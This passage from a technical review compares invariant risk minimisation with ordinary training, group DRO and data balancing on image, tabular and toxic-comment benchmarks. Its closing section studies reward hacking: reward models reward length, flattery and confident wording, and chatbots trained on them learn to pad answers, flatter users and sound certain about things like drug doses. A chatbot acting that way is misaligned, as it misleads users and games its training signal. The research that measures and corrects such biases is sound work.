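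Algorithms that search for causes fared no better. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) identified at least one cause in only one of the six tasks for which Nastl and Hardt report its results. Another algorithm, PC, identified causes in four of 14 tasks, but some of them were odd. For example, it identified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when working fewer weeks is more plausibly a result of unemployment.

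Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that they may have sorted the features wrongly. To see how much this mattered, they removed each feature in turn from the causal list and added each missing feature in turn to the generous list. They also tried 500 random subsets of features for every task. These checks required another 468,000 models. With one exception, no subset significantly outperformed the full set.

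The exception was the task about pupils at new schools, the only one where dropping features improved results. Every subset that beat the full set left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding numbers. Yet that skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, since some skills are harder than others. Nastl and Hardt couldn't explain this result. One possible explanation is that schools teach skills to different standards, so a true cause has a different effect at each school.

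### Why the theory survives

Nastl and Hardt write that their findings "don't contradict the theory". They argue that ordinary tabular datasets are unlikely to meet the assumptions behind the worst-case guarantee for causal predictors. Their simulations match earlier work showing that a predictor limited to causes performs better only after a strong shift.

They also give a reason why ordinary training should do well here. Suppose, as a case of covariate shift, that a new region has the same kinds of people as the old one but in different proportions, and that the likelier outcome for each kind of person is the same in both. If a 20-year-old without qualifications is more likely than not to be unemployed in the old region, for example, the best guess for that person is unemployment in the new region too. A model that approximates the best rule for all the available features in one region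 then also approximates it in the other.

That explanation can't cover every task, given the drop of 34 points at new schools. Nastl and Hardt note that social scientists rarely expect a causal relationship to be the same everywhere. For example, smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. On this account, ordinary training didn't solve distribution shift, but the causal relationship changed too, so a predictor restricted to it gained nothing by ignoring the other cues.

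They conclude that the burden is now on supporters of causal methods to find real datasets on which those methods succeed. They suggest trying to predict deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, or deaths in a hospital that has changed its record-keeping system. In both cases, a model could learn patterns that reflect the institution that produced its training data rather than the patients.

### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shifts

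Advocates of invariance reply that these tests couldn't have shown the benefit. In most benchmarks, models that are more accurate in familiar environments are also more accurate in new ones, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this pattern is a sign of a flawed test, because if relying on misleading cues reduced accuracy in the new environment, the models that exploited them best in training would do worse there.

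A small example shows when that happens. Suppose how hostile a comment's wording is indicates the right label 75% of the time on every forum, and whether the comment mentions a certain group indicates it 85% of the time on the training forums. Three moderators differ only in how often they follow the mention instead of the hostility.

| How often the moderator follows the mention | Training forums | New forum where the mention is right 80% of the time | New forum where it is right 60% of the time | New forum where it is right 10% of the time |
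|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half the time | 80% | 77.5% | 67.5% | 42.5% |
| Always | 85% | 80% | 60% | 10% |

On the forum where the mention is right 80% of the time, the moderator that depends on it most is the most accurate, even though the mention is still a spurious cue and has become less reliable. The ranking flips only when the mention is right less than 75% of the time. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states more generally that a benchmark tests for reliance on non-causal cues if their correlation with the label reverses or becomes sufficiently weak in the new environment.

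Salaudeen and colleagues derived necessary and sufficient conditions of this kind, then audited the leading datasets. Most showed accuracy on the line, so by this standard they can't measure robustness to misleading cues. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who designed DomainBed, similarly wrote in a 2020 draft that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably not the relation between image and label. *OoD Bench* (2022) separates benchmarks by two kinds of shift and finds that methods that do well on one kind have limitations on the other.

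The reply is right about what the benchmarks can show. But if a dataset counts as a proper test only when good performance in training predicts failure elsewhere, ordinary training is bound to look bad on the datasets that remain. Results on those datasets would show that misleading cues can do damage, which nobody disputes, but not how often they do, and the earlier break-even calculation depends on that frequency.

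IRM doesn't necessarily succeed where ordinary training fails. Colored MNIST, with its reversed colours, is the only DomainBed dataset built to punish reliance on a misleading cue. IRM scored half a point higher than ordinary training on it when settings were chosen using held-out examples from the training environments. Better datasets would not solve that problem. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of Salaudeen and colleagues' work, recommends that developers consider other criteria for choosing a model if their evaluations don't reflect the intended use.

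The training data also affect what a benchmark can measure. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added one more training environment to Colored MNIST. Accuracy in the reversed environment stayed far below the typical level when colour had its usual meaning in the added environment, but the gap was much smaller when colour was mostly reversed in the added environment. This held across the methods compared, which suggests that one well-chosen source of data can provide much of the robustness that an invariance penalty is supposed to provide.

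Reversals do occur outside the laboratory. Stanford HAI describes a set of lung images in which patients with a collapsed lung often had a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would appear accurate on those images but would miss undiagnosed patients, the ones who need it. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023) reports several natural datasets on which higher accuracy in the familiar environment goes with lower accuracy in the new one, and says earlier studies missed such cases because their methods were flawed.

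### Failures inside a good average

The line can also hide failures within a single dataset. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 varied models for each of several benchmarks. They then searched the test data for examples where the models that did best in familiar environments did worst. They used some of the models for the search and others to check that the result wasn't a fluke.

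| Test data | Number of examples | Largest subset found with a clearly negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Animals at another camera trap | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Objects in another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 |

A correlation counted as clearly negative if it was below −0.3. On the full set of chest X-rays, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data was 0.86. On the 55,000 images that the search selected, it was −0.60. As models improved overall, they became worse at handling patients with certain conditions around the lungs and heart. Among the camera-trap photos, the search selected infrared pictures and partly hidden bobcats but left out bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. About half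 of a well-known set of online comments also showed a negative correlation.

These subsets aren't just collections of difficult examples, since the correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong and strongly positive on random selections. A misleading cue could produce a negative correlation, but so could a difference in labeling. If radiologists at the new hospital use "no finding" a little differently, a model that has learned the old hospitals' usage more exactly will disagree with them more often, and discarding cues would not fix that.

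The search also used the test labels, which a developer doesn't have. It can show after the fact that some patients are worse off with a model that is better on average, but a hospital can't use it to identify those patients in advance. A negative correlation on these images also doesn't imply that IRM would do better on them.

### Large pretrained models

Most of this evidence comes from networks that are small by current standards. Even Salaudeen and colleagues' 2025 study of hidden failures used language models ranging from BERT (2018) to GPT-2 (2019). Large models learn from vast collections of images or text before they are adapted to a particular task, and this has changed what researchers try to do.

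*Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of programs that label every part of an image, reports that older methods tried to extract features from the training environments that would work elsewhere. Newer methods assume that the pretrained model already has such features and try not to damage them while adapting it. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning* reports that large models already do well on data like DomainNet without any training for the task, and that combining several models often brings substantial gains, unlike many specialised methods. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), which studies changes in the relation P(Y|X) itself, still describes ordinary training as "hard to beat".

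Large models may still rely on misleading cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* tested vision-language models on a benchmark of cases where such cues lead models astray. In mid-2025, the best model answered only 37.9% of the questions correctly, though stronger models have appeared since.

Pretraining also makes the older benchmarks harder to interpret. A model trained on millions of drawings from the web has already seen sketches, so its success on PACS is little evidence of how it would handle something new. A comparable test for a moderation model would use slang that people coined after its training data ended.

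### The shifts that a deployed moderator meets

Whether the benchmark results apply to a harm classifier depends on the shifts it will face. Some will resemble the shifts on which ordinary training did well. If a platform adds a gardening forum, the vocabulary changes, but what counts as an insult stays the same. If the new forum is just friendlier than the old ones, the main change is that abuse is less frequent. Gardner and colleagues found that such changes in label frequency account for much of the lost accuracy, and IRM doesn't correct for them unless the developer rebalances the labels.

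Other shifts do reverse a cue. When the first moderator moved from the trolls' forum to the minority's own, mentions of the minority went from being a sign of abuse to being a sign of a harmless post. This reversal occurs naturally because people generally talk about themselves. Evasion can also reverse a cue, as when the trolls replaced a slur with "plums".

An average can easily hide such a reversal. In Dixon and colleagues' data, only 0.5% of comments contained the word "gay". Suppose the word is equally rare on a new forum and always harmless there, but a moderator deletes every comment containing it. This mistake lowers the moderator's accuracy by half a percentage point, so a rival that avoids it but makes one more error per hundred other comments would have lower accuracy. If a fifth of the forum's comments contained the word, the mistake would lower accuracy by 20 percentage points.

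The benchmark results are therefore a reasonable guide for a platform that cares about its total number of errors, but not for a user whose posts nearly all contain the misleading cue, because that user encounters the reversal routinely. Neither approach has an advantage if what counts as abuse changes.

Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for tests in natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change many things at once without an experimenter. Similarly, a platform could compare comments from before and after a news event that brought a group into the headlines, or label comments from a forum that the group's own members run. If it has only one such forum, it must choose between holding it out and training on it. Holding it out would let the platform choose IRM's settings properly, which made a difference of almost 16 points on Colored MNIST. Training on it might teach an ordinary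 model to ignore the cue without any special method, but the platform would then have no independent way to check that it had.

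## Tests on toxic comments and other text

People can mention a group in many different words, so tests on images and hospital records can't show how a moderator would handle a cue like this. Several teams have compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM) on text, including one that reversed the link between a group and toxicity. Most used IRMv1, the practical version of IRM.

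An early test copied the design of Colored MNIST. In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) added punctuation to sentences labelled positive or negative. In training, most positive sentences ended with a full stop and most negative ones with an exclamation mark. The punctuation disagreed with the label in 20% of sentences in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test. They also flipped a quarter of the labels. A model trained the ordinary way classified 30.4% of the test sentences correctly. A model trained with IRM classified 61.4% correctly, almost the same as a model trained without the added punctuation (61.5%). However, a program can isolate a punctuation mark about as easily as a colour.

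### Comments about groups that attract abuse

Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020) tested a harder cue in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, using Civil Comments, a collection of about 2 million comments from news sites with human ratings of toxicity. For about 450,000 of these, annotators also recorded which groups of people the comment was about. Roughly 28% of the comments about Black people were toxic, compared with 11% of all comments.

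They built two training environments and a test environment of equal size from this collection. Half the comments in each were toxic, and half were about a chosen group. In the first training environment, 80% of the toxic comments were about the group and 80% of the harmless ones were not. In the second, both figures were 90%, and in the test environment both were 10%. A moderator that flagged every comment about the group and nothing else would therefore be right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test.

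A pretrained language model converted each comment into a list of numbers, and a logistic regression predicted toxicity from a weighted sum of those numbers. The table shows the accuracy of both methods on held-out comments from the training environments and on the reversed test.

| Comments about | Training environments: ordinary | Training environments: IRM | Reversed test: ordinary | Reversed test: IRM |
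|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslims | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ people | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| People with mental illnesses or learning disabilities | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

IRM did better than ordinary training in the reversed test for three of the four groups, by 5 to 10 points, but it was still not much better than guessing, which would be right half the time. To estimate the best possible score, Adragna and colleagues trained the same kind of model on about 26,000 comments, half of them toxic, that weren't about any of the groups. That model was right 80.3% of the time. For comments about Black people, IRM closed only about a third of the gap between ordinary training's score and this rough estimate.

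IRM's scores also show that it still used the cue. A model that ignored whether a comment was about Black people should be about equally accurate in training and in the test, but IRM's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 58.1%. IRM depended on the cue less than ordinary training did, though. When Adragna and colleagues gave both models an extra column stating whether each comment was about the group, accuracy in the reversed test fell by an average of about 12 points for ordinary training and about 3 for IRM.

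They also measured fairness in two ways. One, *equalised odds*, compares a moderator's mistakes on comments about a group with its mistakes on other comments. They averaged the difference in false alarms and the difference in missed toxic comments. IRM reduced this gap from 49.6 to 29.8 points for Black people, from 48.8 to 32.5 for Muslims and from 38.2 to 23.6 for LGBTQ people. The gap hardly changed for the fourth group.

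The second measure, *demographic parity*, compares the share of comments about a group that the moderator flags with the share of other comments that it flags. IRM reduced the gap between these shares from 10.3 to 2.4 points for Black people but raised it from 2.3 to 4.3 for LGBTQ people. These figures mean little here because 10% of the comments about the group in the reversed test were toxic and 90% of the others were, so a moderator that made no mistakes would have a gap of 80 points.

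A more serious problem is how Adragna and colleagues chose the settings. They tried 50 random combinations for each method, dropped those that overfitted, and kept the one with the highest combined accuracy on the familiar comments and the reversed test. A developer has no data like the reversed test, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that most of IRM's lead on Colored MNIST disappeared when settings were chosen without such data. A developer who looked only at familiar comments would have seen ordinary training do better for every group.

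### The feature that IRM kept

Adragna and colleagues also investigated what IRM used instead of the group. They replaced the language model with FastText, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers, and combined the lists for each comment in two ways. Adding the lists produces larger totals for longer comments. Averaging them keeps the numbers in the same proportions but removes most of the information about length. Both versions included the extra column about the group.

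| How the words were combined | Training environments: ordinary | Training environments: IRM | Reversed test: ordinary | Reversed test: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 84.5% | 80.0% | 56.5% | 62.3% |
| Average | 85.1% | 50.0% | 12.0% | 50.0% |

When each comment was represented as an average of its words, IRM did no better than chance, even on comments like those in its training data, and ordinary training relied almost entirely on the group. Adragna and colleagues conclude that the stable feature IRM had found was probably comment length.

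Averaging also makes all the numbers smaller, which could explain part of this result. Because the training penalised large weights, smaller numbers may have made it harder for the model to use the words themselves. However, Choe and colleagues' model also averaged its word vectors and could still detect sentiment. Length is the most likely explanation, but a test that changed only the length of comments would be more convincing.

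If the explanation is right, IRM worked as defined. All the environments came from the same news sites, so length had much the same relation to toxicity in each, and nothing in IRM's definition ruled out using it. But length doesn't make a comment toxic, since an insult can be two words long. Adragna and colleagues expect the model to do worse on Twitter, which limits the length of posts. Adding short posts to the training data might have exposed the problem, though IRM might then have had no features left to use.

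### Accuracy on the worst group

The best-known benchmark based on these comments is part of WILDS, a collection of realistic shifts by Koh and colleagues. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) explains that the benchmark divides the comments by whether they are toxic and by which of eight identities they mention, such as female, Muslim or white. This gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. A model's score is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), for example, one classifier did worst on non-toxic comments that mention Black people, classifying only 44% of them correctly.

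The benchmark doesn't test how a model performs on a new forum. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) points out that every group in the test data also appears in the training data, so the training data already contain harmless mentions of these groups, though too few to affect an average.

*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, replaces the average with the error on the worst group:

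min_f max_g E_g[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here E_g is the average over group g, and ℓ is the loss. In practice, the program gives each group a weight and repeats three steps:

1. Measure the current error on each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × error), where η is a small constant, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted error.

If two groups start with equal weights and have errors of 0.2 and 0.8, then with η = 1 their weights become 35% and 65%. The second group counts more in training until its error falls. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research to caution that group DRO needs strong limits on how closely the network fits its data, because a large network can fit every training example perfectly, which leaves no errors to compare.

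The choice of groups matters even more. As the three-variable example showed, minimising the larger of the errors on two forums doesn't stop a model from using a cue that works on both. But in a group such as "harmless comments that mention Muslims", the cue always points to the wrong label, so a model that relies on it has a large error there. To form these groups, someone has to label the cue in the training data.

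Koh and colleagues found that a model trained in the ordinary way correctly classified 92.2% of all comments but only 56.0% of those in its worst group. Group DRO, using only two groups (toxic and harmless) and no information about identities, raised worst-group accuracy to 69.1% and lowered overall accuracy to 90.2%. Giving toxic and harmless comments equal weight did just as well on the worst group, at 69.2%. Much of ordinary training's weakness on that group therefore came from the rarity of toxic comments.

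Koh and colleagues' version of IRM also gave its groups equal weight before adding the invariance penalty, so some or all of any improvement over ordinary training could come from the weighting. *Understanding Domain Generalization* compared the methods on four groups, defined by toxicity and mentions of Black people. In one of its two tests, ordinary training scored 69.2% on the worst group and IRM scored 60.3%. In the other, their scores differed by less than a percentage point.

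Later methods have made limited progress. *Gradient Matching* introduced Fish, which favours adjustments that reduce the error on several groups at once. Fish beat the best of the WILDS methods by 4%, but according to *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), most methods designed for this purpose still struggle to score above the low 70s. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still includes the benchmark among four standard tests for misleading cues.

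### Throwing away comments

Tan and colleagues ran a direct comparison in which the cue reversed between training and test, and they didn't use the test data to choose settings. They trained the language model BERT on comments that either mentioned Black people or didn't. Toxic comments were four times as common in one set as in the other during training, and the ratio was reversed in the test. They repeated the experiment with hate speech from two sources, a white supremacist forum and a collection of artificially generated text. The table shows accuracy on the worst group in the reversed test.

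| Method | Mentions of Black people | Two sources of hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51% | 51% |
| Group DRO | 52% | 50% |
| IRM | 54% | 51% |
| Repeating examples of rare combinations | 67% | 58% |
| Discarding examples of common combinations | 72% | 61% |

The last method performed best by keeping equal numbers of all four combinations of cue and label. Suppose there are 500 comments with the mention, of which 100 are toxic, and 500 without it, of which 400 are toxic. The developer keeps 100 of each combination and discards the other 600 comments. The mention is not linked to toxicity in the remaining comments, so it does not help an ordinary model trained on them predict the label.

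This set-up put IRM and group DRO at a disadvantage. Their two environments were the comments with the mention and the comments without it, and the share of toxic comments was four times as high in one as in the other. Wang and Veitch's analysis implies that IRM can fail in that situation unless the developer first balances the labels in each environment, which can also be done by discarding comments. Group DRO compared errors between the two environments rather than among the four combinations of mention and toxicity, so none of its groups consisted entirely of exceptions.

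Tan and colleagues tested each ordinary model on many mixtures of the same data, from a strong link in one direction to a strong link in the other. On the datasets that combined different sources, worst-group accuracy fell in nearly a straight line as the link moved away from its training value. A developer with labelled comments can run the same check before release, and a steep slope shows that the model depends on the cue. Worst-group accuracy on familiar data was a poor guide to accuracy on the other mixtures.

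### Three ways a shortcut can arise

Results like these made IRM look disappointing for text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) suspected that IRM's results might depend on how the misleading cue arises, and tested three possibilities on three datasets. The tasks were to tell helpful book reviews from unhelpful ones, sort news articles into four topics, and tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions.

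In the first version, Grunenwald and colleagues chose the cue based on the label. They inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout each book review, and the word matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and never in the test. They also flipped a fifth of the training labels so that the reviews' real content would not make the cue unnecessary.

In the second version, a hidden factor influenced both the label and the inserted word. The word followed the hidden factor closely in training and was always its opposite in the test.

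The third version created the cue by selecting examples, without inserting anything. For book reviews, most helpful examples had high star ratings and most unhelpful ones had low ratings, while the test contained only exceptions to this pattern. For news and film plots, the cue was text length.

The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy from using IRM instead of ordinary training. The first number is the change while the cue holds, and the second is the change after it reverses.

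| Origin of the cue | Book reviews | News | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | −5.6, +55.5 | −4.1, +38.1 | −2.2, +58.1 |
| A hidden common cause | −3.6, +13.7 | −11.7, +45.5 | −2.2, +6.9 |
| Selection | −5.5, +17.7 | −4.5, +8.0 | −7.8, +49.2 |

IRM gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points when the cue reversed and lost between 2.2 and 11.7 when it didn't. By the same break-even calculation as in the three-variable example, IRM has the higher average accuracy if the chance of a reversal is above about 4% in its best case (film plots with inserted words) and above 36% in its worst (news selected by length). The threshold is about 32% for the comments about Black people in Adragna and colleagues' study.

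Text length causes neither a film's genre nor a comment's toxicity. IRM relied on length less for film plots, where its link to the label differed between environments, but apparently kept using it for comments, where the link was the same. IRM can separate causes from other features only by whether their link to the label changes between environments, so its results depended on how the researchers had divided the data.

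IRM succeeded with film plots even though the genre comes before the description, and IRM can fail on such anti-causal tasks. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the share of each genre constant, which avoids the problem. They warn that the result wouldn't necessarily hold if one genre became more common.

The results also depend on the flipped labels. In trial runs on news with inserted words, ordinary training reached 80.7% accuracy on the reversed test when all the labels were correct, compared with 73.3% for IRM at the penalty weight that Grunenwald and colleagues later adopted. When a quarter of the labels were flipped, ordinary training fell to 30.9% and IRM scored 80.5%. With correct labels, the articles' content predicted the label better than the cue did, so ordinary training gained less from relying on the cue.

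There are two other reasons for caution. Grunenwald and colleagues, like Adragna and colleagues, chose the penalty's weight based on accuracy on reversed data, although several weights gave similar results in many of the tests. In the trial runs with a hidden common cause, ordinary training beat IRM on every dataset and at every rate of label flipping, which is hard to reconcile with the gains in the main results.

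### Biographies and actors' names

Inserted words are artificial, so Grunenwald and colleagues also used about 397,000 short biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. The model had to tell two professions apart, such as physician and nurse. In training, 99% of the people in one environment and 80% in the other had the gender more common in their profession, while in the test nobody did. The model didn't receive gender as a separate input, but names and pronouns often reveal it.

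Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy in the test rose from 43.4% with ordinary training to 78.8% with IRM. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies, where models are more likely to rely on gender. For the five most similar pairs, accuracy rose from 28.3% to 72.3%, and for the five least similar from 58.4% to 85.3%. IRM raised accuracy on attorneys and paralegals from 8.4% to 47.1%, but that is still worse than guessing.

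This is the most encouraging result for moderation, because people express gender in many ways, just as they refer to groups in many ways. But Grunenwald and colleagues again flipped a quarter of the training labels and set the proportions of men and women themselves.

A test with film reviews gave a less favourable result. In 5% of the reviews, a program replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman's or Adam Sandler's. Freeman's name always appeared with praise in one training environment and did so 85% of the time in the other, and Sandler's appeared with criticism at the same rates. Unlike "moon" and "sun", these names may already have had positive or negative associations in the language model.

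| Test reviews | Ordinary training | IRM with a strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name agrees with the review | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the review | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| All three together | 73.9% | 70.4% |

The strong penalty made the model much less sensitive to the names but lowered its overall accuracy. A penalty a tenth as strong raised overall accuracy slightly, to 74.5%, but left most of the sensitivity. On a platform where every review had either its original text or a misleading name, the strong penalty would improve accuracy only if at least three in ten reviews had a misleading name.

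The strong penalty also overcorrected. The model became more accurate on positive reviews when they contained Sandler's name, although it would be expected to associate that name with criticism. Freeman's name still caused errors on negative reviews. These opposite effects partly cancelled in the average, so the model looked less sensitive to names than it was. A moderation model could have the same problem if a penalty made it too lenient towards comments about one group but left it too harsh towards comments about another.

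In all these experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained only a final layer that computes weighted sums. This makes the comparison easier to interpret, but developers often adjust the whole model, which gives it more ways to lower the penalty while still relying on the cue. They also didn't compare IRM with group DRO or reweighting.

### Cues that occur naturally

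In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) had already adjusted a whole language model and found a much smaller advantage. They chose *natural language inference*, a task in which a program decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Datasets for this task contain well-known shortcuts. For example, a second sentence with a negative word often contradicts the first, and one that repeats most of the first sentence's words often follows from it.

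The experiments became more realistic in three stages. The first used strings of letters, the second added an artificial marker to real sentences, and the third used shortcuts already in the data. In each stage, the shortcut's reliability differed between two training environments. The scores below are for examples where the shortcut points to the wrong answer.

| Task and cue | Ordinary training | IRM |
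|---|---|---|
| Letters with an added letter | 0% | 100% |
| Real sentences with an added marker | 79.2% | 83.5% |
| Real sentences, wording of the second sentence | 62.6% | 65.1% |
| Real sentences, words shared by both sentences | 62.7 | 64.1 |

The last row uses the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, because the classes were unequal in size. IRM's lead in that row was smaller than the variation between its training runs.

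IRM's lead over ordinary training shrank for two reasons. Real sentences contain enough other information that ordinary training didn't depend entirely on the cue, and when the cue was part of normal language, IRM couldn't separate it cleanly from the meaning. For shortcuts in the second sentence, IRM lost 6 points when the cue was helpful and gained only 2.5 when it was misleading, so IRM would do better on average only if the cue had a more than 70% chance of being misleading.

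Some of the remaining errors may come from disputed labels rather than from the cue. Dranker and colleagues found that human annotators disagreed more about the examples in which the wording of the second sentence was misleading, and no training method can be expected to match labels that people dispute.

IRM's small gains also didn't carry over to other tests of the same weaknesses. One test set was designed to catch models that rely on shared words. The model had to recognise, for example, that "the dog chased the cat" doesn't imply "the cat chased the dog", and both methods were right on less than 1% of pairs like this.

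Dranker and colleagues then varied the training data. IRM tended to beat ordinary training when the misleading cue appeared in most examples, the cue was strongly linked to the label, and there was plenty of data. When any of these conditions was missing, the advantage often disappeared, and some training runs produced models that gave nearly random answers. This is discouraging for moderation, where many misleading cues are rare, as the word "gay" was in Dixon and colleagues' data.

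### What the successful tests had in common

IRM did best when the cue was easy to isolate and more reliable in training than the true content. Flipping labels helped make the cue more reliable than the content in Choe and colleagues' sentences and in the biographies. Civil Comments has no flipped labels, but its ratings are still inconsistent because raters disagree about harm.

The training environments also had to differ in how reliably the spurious feature predicted the label. Choe and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST by varying how often colour disagreed with the label in the two environments. A difference of 5 percentage points was enough for IRM to do better than guessing, and larger differences helped more.

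They then kept the colours as in the original experiment, where the rates of disagreement differed by 10 points, and varied how many labels they flipped in each environment. This made the digit's shape less reliable in one environment than in the other. IRM performed well when the flip rates differed by 5 points. At 10 points, shape was exactly as unstable as colour, and IRM did no better than guessing. At larger differences, it relied increasingly on colour, as ordinary training does.

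This is a particular danger for judgments of harm. If raters' judgments of attacks vary more between two forums than how often a mention accompanies abuse, IRM may keep the mention as a predictor and discard the attack. A developer could reduce the risk by having the same people rate comments from both forums, provided they apply the same standard to both.

The successful tests also depended on knowing the cue in advance. Adragna and colleagues needed group labels to build their environments. Dranker and colleagues trained separate models on the known shortcuts and used those models' predictions to sort the examples. A developer who knows the cue could balance the data directly. In Adragna and colleagues' training environments, 15% of the comments broke the pattern, so keeping these and an equal number of the rest would remove the pattern and leave 30% of the data. Adragna and colleagues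 didn't try this, but in Tan and colleagues' tests, balancing beat IRM by 18 points on mentions of Black people and by 10 on hate speech.

IRM would have a clearer advantage if the environments already existed and nobody had noticed the cue. Adragna and colleagues suggest treating the sections of a large site such as Reddit as environments, because their topics and opinions differ widely. Neither they nor Grunenwald and colleagues tried this, so the gains in both studies come from environments built around a cue the researchers already knew.

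## Invariance in language models, reward models and safety classifiers

Most of the text experiments trained a classifier to label sentences, but a chatbot learns to avoid harm less directly, through a reward model's scores. Any misleading cue that affects those scores can also shape the chatbot's answers, as in the earlier example of replies that kept getting longer.

### How a mild preference becomes a strong one

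A standard reward model gives every answer a score r. It estimates the chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 as

1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

Suppose raters choose the longer answer in 70% of pairs that are otherwise equally good. The best fit then gives longer answers a lead of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Next, developers train the chatbot to raise its average score, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. At the optimum, the probability of each answer is proportional to

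original probability × exp(r/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, a lead of 0.85 multiplies the odds of a long answer over an equally good short one by about 4,800. Real training may stop short of this optimum, but it moves in the same direction.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (*One Bias After Another*, 2026) looked for such cues in five reward models, including the one that then led a standard benchmark. On school maths questions, they tested whether the models ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, then repeated the test with a padded version of the same correct answer. An older reward model did much better with the padded version. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove the bias towards longer answers, did worse with it because they sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

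All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer began with that phrase, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to sound certain about drug doses whether or not it had good reason to be.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) connects failures of this kind to causal misidentification, in which a reward model is accurate on its training data but fails in new situations because it hasn't learned the underlying causes. According to the paper, averaging several reward models helps but doesn't eliminate the problem.

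### Removing a cue that someone has named

The most direct remedy adapts the invariance penalty of Veitch and colleagues. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sort answers into bins by a suspected cue, such as length, and add a penalty when the distribution of the reward model's outputs differs between bins. One version compares the bins using all the answers, and the other compares them separately for preferred and rejected answers.

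To test the penalty on flattery, they placed "Yes, you are right." before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They then trained chatbots on the resulting reward models and sampled 50 answers to each test question. In other tests, the chatbot classified reviews as positive or negative after training on data in which every positive review mentioned a chosen subject, such as food. The accuracies below are for reviews that mention the subject, averaged over three subjects per dataset.

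| Result | Ordinary reward model | Penalty across all answers | Penalty within preferred and rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions for which all 50 answers contained the flattering phrase | 92.7% | 62.6% | 19.8% |
| Accuracy on Yelp reviews | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| Accuracy on film reviews | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
| Accuracy on shoe reviews | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% |

The gains are large, but the better version changes from row to row. According to Veitch and colleagues' theory, the right choice depends on the causal direction. But all three review datasets have the same kind of label and the same kind of planted link, so the theory gives a developer no obvious reason to expect different results for film reviews and shoe reviews.

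Wang and colleagues tested harm only in the form of discrimination, so their results don't show whether the reward model recognises dangerous advice. They asked, for example, whether a patient of a given age, race and gender should get priority for a kidney transplant, and measured how much those details influenced the answer. The average influence fell from 0.121 with an ordinary reward model to 0.058 with the version that applied the penalty across all answers, and to 0.084 with the other version. But in questions that implied gender without stating it, the other version increased gender's influence from 0.181 to 0.264.

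Fein and colleagues remove a named cue without retraining. A reward model represents each question and answer as a long list of numbers, h. They subtract the average list for short answers from the average for long ones, which gives a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then replace h with

h − (p·h)p

so that nothing along that direction reaches the final score. This reduced the biases involving length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of the options, with no significant loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. Flattery resisted the treatment, as did a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Neither seems to lie along a single direction. A judgment of harm, which depends on who is asking and why, probably doesn't either.

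### Causal rubrics, step by step

Naming the cue is the hard part when nobody knows what a reward model has learned. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to get round this by naming the causes of quality instead. Their method, Crome, works as follows:

1. A large language model lists the attributes that ought to determine quality for the task, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
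2. It rewrites existing answers along one attribute at a time, improving a weak answer or spoiling a good one, and changes as little else as possible. Each rewrite and its original form a new pair with a known winner.
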